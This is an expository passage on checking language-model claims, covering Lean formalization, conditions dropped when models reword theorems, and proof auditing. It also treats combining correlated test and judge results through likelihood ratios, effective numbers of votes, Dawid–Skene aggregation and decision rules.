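Testers who know whether the original claim is true can detect the first two kinds of error by trying to prove and disprove the formal version. This doesn't work for a new claim, whose truth is unknown, and it misses changes that don't affect the truth value. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) therefore uses Lean to check the proof and a language model to judge whether the statement matches the claim, though the translator and the judge could make the same error.

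A reader has to compare only the statement and its definitions with the original claim, because the kernel checks the proof. For matrix multiplication, Maier could read the short file that defines the exponent instead of the 257,771 lines behind it. This reading showed that the Lean theorem covers methods that add, subtract and multiply, while the paper's theorem also allows division. Strassen proved in 1973 that division does not change the exponent over infinite fields, so the difference is small. The Lean theorem also leaves out the paper's exact minimum number of operations for matrices of a given size.

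Extra theorems can confirm that definitions mean what they should. Ramos and colleagues defined derivatives by manipulating formulas, then proved they agree with the ordinary derivatives of calculus. Go Check Yourself used OpenAI's work to prove a minimum size for circuits that test whether the words in a list are all different. A statement about all such circuits would be trivially true if none existed, so the audit also constructed one for every word length.

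### Conditions hidden in the vocabulary

A model can drop a condition while rewording a theorem, before anyone checks the proof in a program such as Lean. For example, every vector space has a basis, a set of elements whose multiples add up to each element of the space in exactly one way. The multipliers in a vector space come from a field, where one can divide by anything except zero. A module is a more general structure whose multipliers may come from a system such as the integers, where one cannot divide 1 by 2. "Every module has a basis" sounds like a more general wording of the same theorem, but it is false. One counterexample is the module over the integers with just two elements, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. Multiplying the element 1 by 1 or by 3 gives the same result, so there is never just one way to build it.

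The accurate translation is "every module over a field has a basis". The words "vector space" carry the condition about fields without stating it, so the translator has to notice it and write it out. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Objects Without Morphisms*, tested whether seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, do this:

| Direction of the translation | Covers more than the original | Covers less than the original |
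|---|---|---|
| To more general language | 60.6% | 0% |
| To more specific language | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The models mostly replaced the terms and took the statement's scope from the new vocabulary, whereas random carelessness would have produced errors in both directions. All seven models showed this pattern, although the most capable one widened statements least. Telling a model to state every condition it needed raised the share of translations that included the hidden condition to 89.2%, but the model also kept the condition more often where the specific vocabulary already implied it.

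Some of these wider statements are true, because certain facts about vector spaces hold for all modules. When the wider statement is false, a check can still miss the error if it compares the two versions only on vector spaces, where they agree. Formalizing the statement forces someone to specify which scalars the module uses, but the kernel cannot check whether that choice matches the original. The tests for faithful rewording described earlier therefore need a separate question about which objects each version covers.

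### Auditing proofs in ordinary language

Most proofs are never formalized in Lean, because translation takes a lot of work and Lean's libraries don't yet cover all of modern mathematics. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) studied what models produce when nobody picks out the successes. They drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics papers and tried GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro and GPT-6 Astra Pro in that order on each, moving to the next model only if the previous one left the conjecture unresolved. The models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. A new instance of the same model then reviewed each one and accepted 84%.

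That figure is not an accuracy rate, because no expert judged the mathematics. The reviewer may miss the same errors as the solver, as the earlier experiments on self-checking showed. It could also be too strict. In some cases it appeared to reject a proof because of an edge case that the conjecture's authors probably never meant to include.

Many of the counterexamples relied on a condition missing from the conjecture's statement. One model refuted a conjecture with the trivial group, which has a single element, and another used a graph with a single point, labeling it a "literal counterexample". The mathematicians who posed those conjectures probably assumed that such cases didn't count, and the prompts had asked the models to interpret each conjecture as it was intended. A proof checker would accept these refutations if the formal statement left out the same condition.

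The sample also contained proofs that weren't derived independently. The first model could search the web, and nine of the proofs concerned conjectures that someone had already settled in a later paper. Jenne and colleagues found an independent argument in only three of the nine.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) aims to keep some of Lean's advantages without writing proofs in Lean. A model rewrites a proof into short blocks of ordinary English, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. A model then checks each block separately, assuming the earlier results it cites are correct. The method includes another step to determine which objections are serious.

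In one competition proof, an early result was that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step wrongly inferred that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. This error is easy to miss in a long argument, but the block containing the step stated the premise right next to the conclusion, and the checker caught the error.

Barkallah and colleagues compared the method with direct review, in which a model is asked to find errors in the original proof. The most informative test used 16 AI-written proofs of research problems, in which expert referees had found 24 errors. In a single run, the new method found 66% of the errors and direct review found 54%. About three-quarters of each method's objections were correct. The sample is small, and the gap is roughly three errors. Combining the objections from several runs raised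 the new method's share to 71% but hardly helped direct review, which suggests that direct review kept missing the same errors.

Barkallah and colleagues also collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. Even after eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors, so finding no error in a lemma is only modest evidence that it is right. These tests used GPT-5.4 mini, and stronger models did better on a smaller set of papers. The rewriting step can also change what a proof says, much as a Lean translation can change a theorem, so a model compares the two versions and repairs any differences. Without this comparison, the results were worse but still better than those of direct review.

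## Combining the results of several tests

Few claims come with a proof that a program can check. For the rest, a tester usually has several imperfect results, such as a passed rewording test and a re-derivation that agreed with the claim. The confidence these results justify together depends on how often a false claim would pass all the tests.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Suppose 70% of a model's claims of a certain kind are true. A rewording test passes 90% of the true claims and 50% of the false ones, and a re-derivation agrees with 80% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. These invented rates give likelihood ratios of 1.8 and 8. If the two tests are independent given the truth, the tester can multiply the starting odds of 7 to 3 by both ratios:

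7/3 × 1.8 × 8 = 33.6, or a 97% chance that the claim is true.

"Independent given the truth" means that a false claim that passes the first test is no more likely than any other false claim to pass the second, and that the same holds among true claims. But the false claims that survive rewording are often stable errors, which a re-deriver may well repeat. If re-derivations agree with 40% of these survivors, the second ratio falls from 8 to 2. For 1,000 claims, the results are:

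| | True claims left | False claims left | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| After passing the rewording test | 630 | 150 | 81% |
| After an agreeing re-derivation, if the tests are independent | 504 | 15 | 97% |
| After an agreeing re-derivation, if it matches 40% of the surviving false claims | 504 | 60 | 89% |

The shared errors leave four times as many false claims and mean that the original 10% was wrong for these claims. If re-derivations agreed with only 10% of all 300 false claims, they could agree with at most 30 of the 150 survivors, or 20%, and the final figure would be 94%. A rate of 40% among the survivors implies that the tester measured the 10% on easier errors, such as slips in division.

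A tester can always multiply the ratios safely by calculating the second test's ratio from its pass rates among claims that have already passed the first. If the tests are independent, the tester doesn't need to measure those rates separately.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Majority voting improves accuracy only under a similar condition. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published a theorem about groups voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that every voter has the same chance p of being right, that p is more than one half, and that the voters' errors are independent. As the group grows (keeping the number of voters odd to avoid ties), the majority then becomes more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100%. If p is 70%, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% with nine. If p is below one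 half, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. With p at 40%, the majority of a group of nine is right only 27% of the time.

A model with an average accuracy of 70% may not satisfy these assumptions. It could be right every time on 70 questions out of 100 and wrong every time on the other 30. Its samples would then agree on every question, and a vote over nine of them would be no more accurate than a single answer.

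### The effective number of votes

One can calculate how many independent votes a set of correlated votes is worth. Take k voters with the same error rate, and let each vote's error be 1 if the vote is wrong and 0 if it is right. Call the variance of each error v and the mean error correlation between pairs r. The average of the k errors is the share of voters who are wrong. Its variance adds up k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of rv, one for each ordered pair, and divides the total by k²:

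(kv + k(k − 1)rv) / k² = v(1 + (k − 1)r) / k.

For n independent votes, the variance would be v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With no correlation, n equals k, and with a correlation of 1, all the votes together are worth one. For a correlation r between these extremes, n approaches 1/r as k grows, so at a correlation of 0.4 a thousand voters are worth only about 2.5 independent votes. The statistician Leslie Kish popularized the formula for surveys, where people from the same neighborhood tend to give similar answers.

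### Nine judges worth two votes

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and their most common label served as the answer key. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine models together were worth 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five were worth about 1.96.

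All nine judges in Kohli's study gave the same label to 319 pairs, and they were right on 290 of these (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong, instead of 9.1%. Unanimity occurred on 40% of the pairs where the majority was right (290 of 720) and 10% of those where it was wrong (29 of 280), which gives a likelihood ratio of 3.9. The single re-derivation in the invented example had a likelihood ratio more than twice as high as these nine matching answers from seven families.

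The results were similar on three other sets of questions:

| Task | Effective votes | Nine-judge vote | Best single judge | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between sentences (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between sentences (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two responses (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

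The last column comes from simulated judges with the same error patterns as the real ones. For the first three tasks, Kohli let these patterns vary with how much people had disagreed about each item, to account for some of the difference in difficulty. On MNLI, this explained only 6.8% of the gap between the real and simulated votes, or 13.5% with finer levels of difficulty. But people and models may find different items difficult, so difficulty could explain more of the gap than these figures suggest.

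Changing the instructions or reversing the order of the labels hardly affected the number of effective votes. Asking the judges to reason before answering lowered it slightly, to 1.94. Keeping only the best judge from each family, seven in all, also lowered it slightly, to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the three language tasks. The comparison favors people because their majority defines the right answer, so a mistake that most of them make is scored as correct instead of counting as a shared error, as it would for models. Kohli also drew the ten labels from pooled annotations instead of following ten actual people, so individual habits could not affect the result.

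### When a vote loses to its best member

A majority vote can be much more accurate than the average model in it and still be less accurate than the best one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, the 15 models ranged from 57.7% to 90.5% accuracy on 305 multiple-choice questions and averaged about 75%. Their majority vote scored 84.3%, and four of the models scored higher.

Chen, whose main study covered 67 models, found a similar pattern in groups of three. Across all 455 trios from a smaller pool of 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the trio's best member on hard questions and 2 points less on easier ones. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. Among models of similar accuracy, combining three different ones beat combining three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points. Combining different models is therefore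 worthwhile if they are about equally good, but a tester who already knows that one is much better is usually better off relying on that one.

If every model gets a question wrong, neither voting nor choosing the best model for each question can produce the right answer, because both can only pick from the models' answers. How often all the models fail together also depends on the question format. For each of 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen removed the options from 79 GPQA questions, there were 10 that every model got wrong, though five language models graded the written answers, so a few of the 10 could be grading errors. With four options and dozens of models, at least one will usually guess correctly, so multiple-choice tests can hide errors that all the models share. A calculator or a direct count can still help when every model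 is wrong, because it can produce an answer that no model gave.

### Averaging numerical estimates

An estimate that is too high can cancel one that is too low, so numerical estimates might seem easier to combine than votes. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested this in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, using 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to measure directly. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and measured errors in powers of ten.

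Averaging thirty answers from one model gave a median error only 1.7% lower than that of a single answer. The answers to each question mostly scattered around the model's own wrong estimate. If they had scattered around the truth, averaging would have cut the error by 74% to 79%. If the true figure is 1 million and a model's answers center on 100 million, averaging more of them only gets closer to 100 million. The error shared by a model's answers to the same question accounted for about 91% of the variance in errors across questions. By the formula above, thirty answers were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers.

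After the researchers subtracted a model's average error on each question, the remaining errors were almost uncorrelated between teammates. The answers were independent in that sense, but Condorcet's theorem and multiplying likelihood ratios both require independence given the truth, which these answers lacked.

Answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.91 for answers from the same model. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team made up of only the most accurate model.

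Teammates in this study could also read one another's answers and revise their own. In teams of five, this reduced the spread by 93% and left the repeated error almost unchanged. By the last round, for most of the models, at least three of the five teammates gave exactly the same number on at least half of the questions. Agreement that follows discussion should not count as extra votes. The models were fairly small and did not reason at length, so leading systems might benefit more from averaging.

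### Estimating error rates without an answer key

If some voters are more reliable than others, their votes should count for more, but measuring reliability usually takes an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a way to estimate it from the votes alone. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out the calculation, which alternates between two estimates:

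1. Start with a provisional answer key, such as the majority answer to each question.
2. Estimate how common each right answer is, and how often each voter gives each answer when a particular answer is right.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each question.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that answer k is right is proportional to

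π(k) × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × … ,

where π(k) is how common answer k is and θ₁(k) is the chance that the first voter would have voted as it did if k were right. This is the same multiplication as before, with estimated rates in place of measured ones. It works well when voters have different habits, such as one that accepts claims too readily and another that rejects too many. It also assumes that their errors are independent given the truth.

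Shared errors can make its results much less accurate. Suppose five voters judge claims as true or false. Three are near copies of one model and always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. The other two make independent errors and are each right 90% of the time. The three copies win every vote, so their answers become the first provisional key. Step 2 then gives the copies a perfect score and the two better voters only 74%, because that is how often they agree with the copies. Repeating the steps changes nothing, and the final answers are right 80% of the time. Counting the three copies as one voter and taking the majority of three votes would raise that to 95%.

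Kohli's results show milder versions of this problem. The Dawid–Skene method scored 70.7% on MNLI, slightly below the plain vote's 72.0%. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5% and closed 10.5% of the gap between the real vote and the simulated independent one. Weighting judges by their measured accuracy closed even less, although it used the answer key to set the weights. No stable method closed more than 11% on any task. A method that also used the error correlations closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain vote on AlphaNLI.

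Later versions of the Dawid–Skene method allow for differences in difficulty between questions, but *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that they still assume independence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop that assumption. They add a term for each pair of judges, so that agreement between two judges who often err together can count for less. The pattern may differ between the two possible answers, since judges might share more errors on, say, toxic comments than on harmless ones. They tested this with six models as judges:

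| Task | Plain vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | With pair terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a passage answers a question | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Whether a comment is toxic | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Whether a summary is accurate | 60% | 61% | 68% |

Kohli concludes that correlation between judges is the bottleneck and that better ways of combining their judgments cannot help much. The gains reported by Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that this conclusion is too general, though the two studies used different tasks. They needed 1,000 to 3,000 items per task to estimate the pair terms, and their main comparison does not include the best single judge. No method of this kind can detect an error that every judge makes in the same way.

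### Whether varied evidence confirms more

Someone with a limited budget has to decide whether to repeat a good test or try a different one. Philosophers of science usually favor trying a different one. William Wimsatt argued in 1981 that a result is more trustworthy if several independent methods lead to it, because separate methods are unlikely to go wrong in the same way. He called such results robust, but warned that robustness can be an illusion. His example was a set of mathematical models in biology in which natural selection between groups was always weak. The models looked different, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made group selection look weaker than it might be.

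Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003 that repeating a test can sometimes confirm a claim more than using a new source. In their model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and endorses claims at random. Let the chance that a source is reliable be 20%, and let an unreliable source endorse any given claim 10% of the time. The probabilities of two endorsements are then:

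| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source, asked twice | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.208 | 0.8 × 0.1² = 0.008 | 26 |
| Two separate sources | (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0784 | (0.8 × 0.1)² = 0.0064 | 12 |

Asking the same source twice supports a claim more strongly than asking two sources once each. A source that endorses claims at random would rarely endorse the same one both times, so the second endorsement is evidence that the source is reliable, which makes the first more credible too. With two sources, neither endorsement is evidence that the other source is reliable.

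Separate sources are better than repeated tests of one source whenever 2(1 − ρ)(1 − a) is less than 1, where ρ is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one endorses a claim. This always holds when a source is more likely than not to be reliable. Repetition can be better only when sources are probably unreliable and rarely endorse the same claim twice by luck.

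The assumption that errors are random often fails for language models. If an unreliable model gives the same wrong answer every time, a second endorsement adds no evidence, and the ratio for asking it twice is 0.28 / 0.08, or 3.5, the same as for asking once. Two separate sources still give 12 as long as they don't share the error. A different method is therefore more useful than repetition for catching a stable error like "6% lower".

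### Choosing a decision rule

A tester also has to turn the results into a decision to accept the claim, reject it or investigate further. A simple vote counts every test equally, which wastes information if one test is much stronger than another. A weighted score adds up the logarithms of the likelihood ratios instead, using a negative number for a failed test. With the invented rates from the start of this section, and assuming independence, the four possible outcomes are:

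| Rewording test | Re-derivation | Score, including starting odds | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Agrees | 3.5 | 97% |
| Fail | Agrees | 1.3 | 79% |
| Pass | Disagrees | −0.1 | 48% |
| Fail | Disagrees | −2.3 | 9% |

The two middle rows would both be ties under a vote. Based on the score, the claim is probably true if it failed only the rewording test, but about as likely to be true as false if it failed only the re-derivation test.

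Software can learn the weights if it has enough questions with known answers. In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) trained a program to choose among the answers of three small models, using how similar the answers were, which model gave each one and how sound its reasoning looked. The program was right on 60.3% of new questions, compared with 55.6% for the best single model and 52.2% for a vote. Combining models can beat the best one, though these models were old and the program was trained on 3,200 labeled questions of the same kinds.

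#### Rejecting a claim after any failure

Requiring a claim to pass every test is stricter. In the invented example, 72% of true claims and 5% of false ones would pass both tests if the tests were independent, a ratio of 14. With the shared errors, 20% of false claims would pass both, and the ratio would fall to 3.6. This rule also rejects more true claims as tests are added. Ten independent tests that each pass 95% of true claims would together reject 40% of them. A single failure should be enough to reject a claim if true claims almost never fail that test, as when a confirmed count of the patients contradicts the claim.

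Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, compared several rules using true factual claims and altered versions with a wrong number or name. Three small open models judged each claim from memory. Some of the rules then gave the same models a trusted reference text for certain claims:

| Rule | Number errors: false claims accepted | True claims accepted | Name errors: false claims accepted | True claims accepted |
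|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept if two of three judges agree | 43% | 58% | 12% | 64% |
| Accept only if all three agree | 20% | 27% | 4% | 39% |
| Look up the claims on which they disagree | 20% | 76% | 4% | 84% |
| Look up every claim the majority accepts | 0% | 58% | 0% | 64% |
| Look up every claim | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

For number errors, requiring unanimity halved the share of false claims accepted, but it also halved the share of true claims accepted. The likelihood ratio stayed at about 1.4, so the panel's approval was no stronger evidence that a claim was true. For name errors, requiring unanimity raised the ratio from 5 to 11.

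Many systems focus their extra effort on disputed claims, as the third rule does. This rescues many true claims, but it cannot catch false claims that all three judges accept. Looking up the accepted claims caught these. Compared with looking up every claim, it took 50% fewer reference checks for number errors and 62% fewer for name errors. But it left more than a third of the true claims rejected, so it suits cases where accepting a false claim does much more harm than losing a true one.

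The perfect scores are a best case, because the altered claims directly contradicted their references. In a separate test on scientific claims, a simple search program found the references but often missed the relevant evidence. Looking up accepted claims still reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21% to about 2%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted from 60% to about 30%.

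#### Running cheap tests first

Running the cheaper test first can save money when its result decides what happens next. In the invented example, dropping the claims that fail rewording would leave 780 of the 1,000 for the more expensive re-derivation, but would also discard 70 true claims. Accepting every claim that passes rewording, without re-derivation, is riskier because 150 of the 300 false claims would get through.

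Chen tested a two-stage system in which GPT-5-nano answered each question five times and passed it to the more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 if the answers disagreed too much. The system was about 12 percentage points more accurate than passing on the same share of questions at random. When Chen added noise to the agreement score until it was no better than chance at identifying wrong answers, the advantage nearly disappeared. The savings from such a system therefore depend on whether the cheap test can detect the errors that matter.

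A strong test should count for more than one vote. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models judge whether 3,241 programs were correct, then replaced one vote with the result of running a fifth of the available tests. Replacing one vote can change a decision only if the original vote was 4 to 3, which happened for 16% of the programs. Replacing a vote on the majority side raised accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%. But 370 of the panel's 569 errors were made by larger majorities, so replacing one vote could not correct them. The test results alone were right 87.6% of the time. They had an advantage, because Shu defined a correct program as one that passed all the available tests, so a correct program could never fail the fifth that was run. Even so, a weighted score would have let the test results overrule a 5–2 or 6–1 majority.

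### Measuring the rates

All these calculations require pass rates for true and false claims. The best source is a set of the same model's claims about similar questions with known answers. Planted errors are easier to collect but may be easier or harder to catch than the model's own. Old public questions can make the tests look more reliable than they are if the models saw the answers in training. The share of true claims in the sample gives the starting odds, as long as the tester hasn't chosen the sample to contain more errors than usual.

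The tester then runs every test on every claim, including claims that fail early, and records each claim's combination of results. Multiplying the tests' separate pass rates would again assume that the tests are independent. In a subset of the number errors in Zhou and Lin's study, all three judges accepted 15.9% of the false claims, about three times the product of their separate rates. For name errors, the figure was 3.1%, about 18 times the product. The judges were much less likely to all accept a wrong name than a wrong number, even though assuming independence was less accurate for names, so a tester should look at the actual joint rate as well as how far it exceeds the product.

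These rates can be quite uncertain. If 5 of 100 false claims pass both tests, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%. With 72% of true claims passing, the likelihood ratio could be from 6 to 44, and a claim that started with a 70% probability of being true could end up from 94% to 99%. Adding more true claims to the sample would hardly narrow these ranges. A small sample in which no false claims pass isn't much reassurance either, since 0 out of 50 is still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%.

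The rates also have to be current. Zhou and Lin first tested a panel on claims that contradicted themselves, which it nearly always caught, and then gradually replaced these with other false claims. When all the false claims had number errors, the panel accepted 43% of them. Measuring again on 190 labeled claims usually revealed the problem once 10% of the false claims had number errors, but did so in only 3 of 10 trials when 10% had name errors. A new model, prompt or subject is a good reason to measure again.

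A report of the result should give the counts behind the rates, the decision rule, every test attempted and what the tests had in common. For the relapse claim, it might read: "The claim passed all five planned rewordings. One re-derivation, by a different model that had not seen the answer, also gave 30%. Both tests used the same copy of the table. Of 400 similar claims from this model, 280 were true. Both tests were passed by 202 of the true claims and 24 of the 120 false ones. We made no other attempts." A reader can then calculate that about 89% of the claims that passed both tests were true (202 of 226), and can see that neither test would have detected a mistake in the copy.
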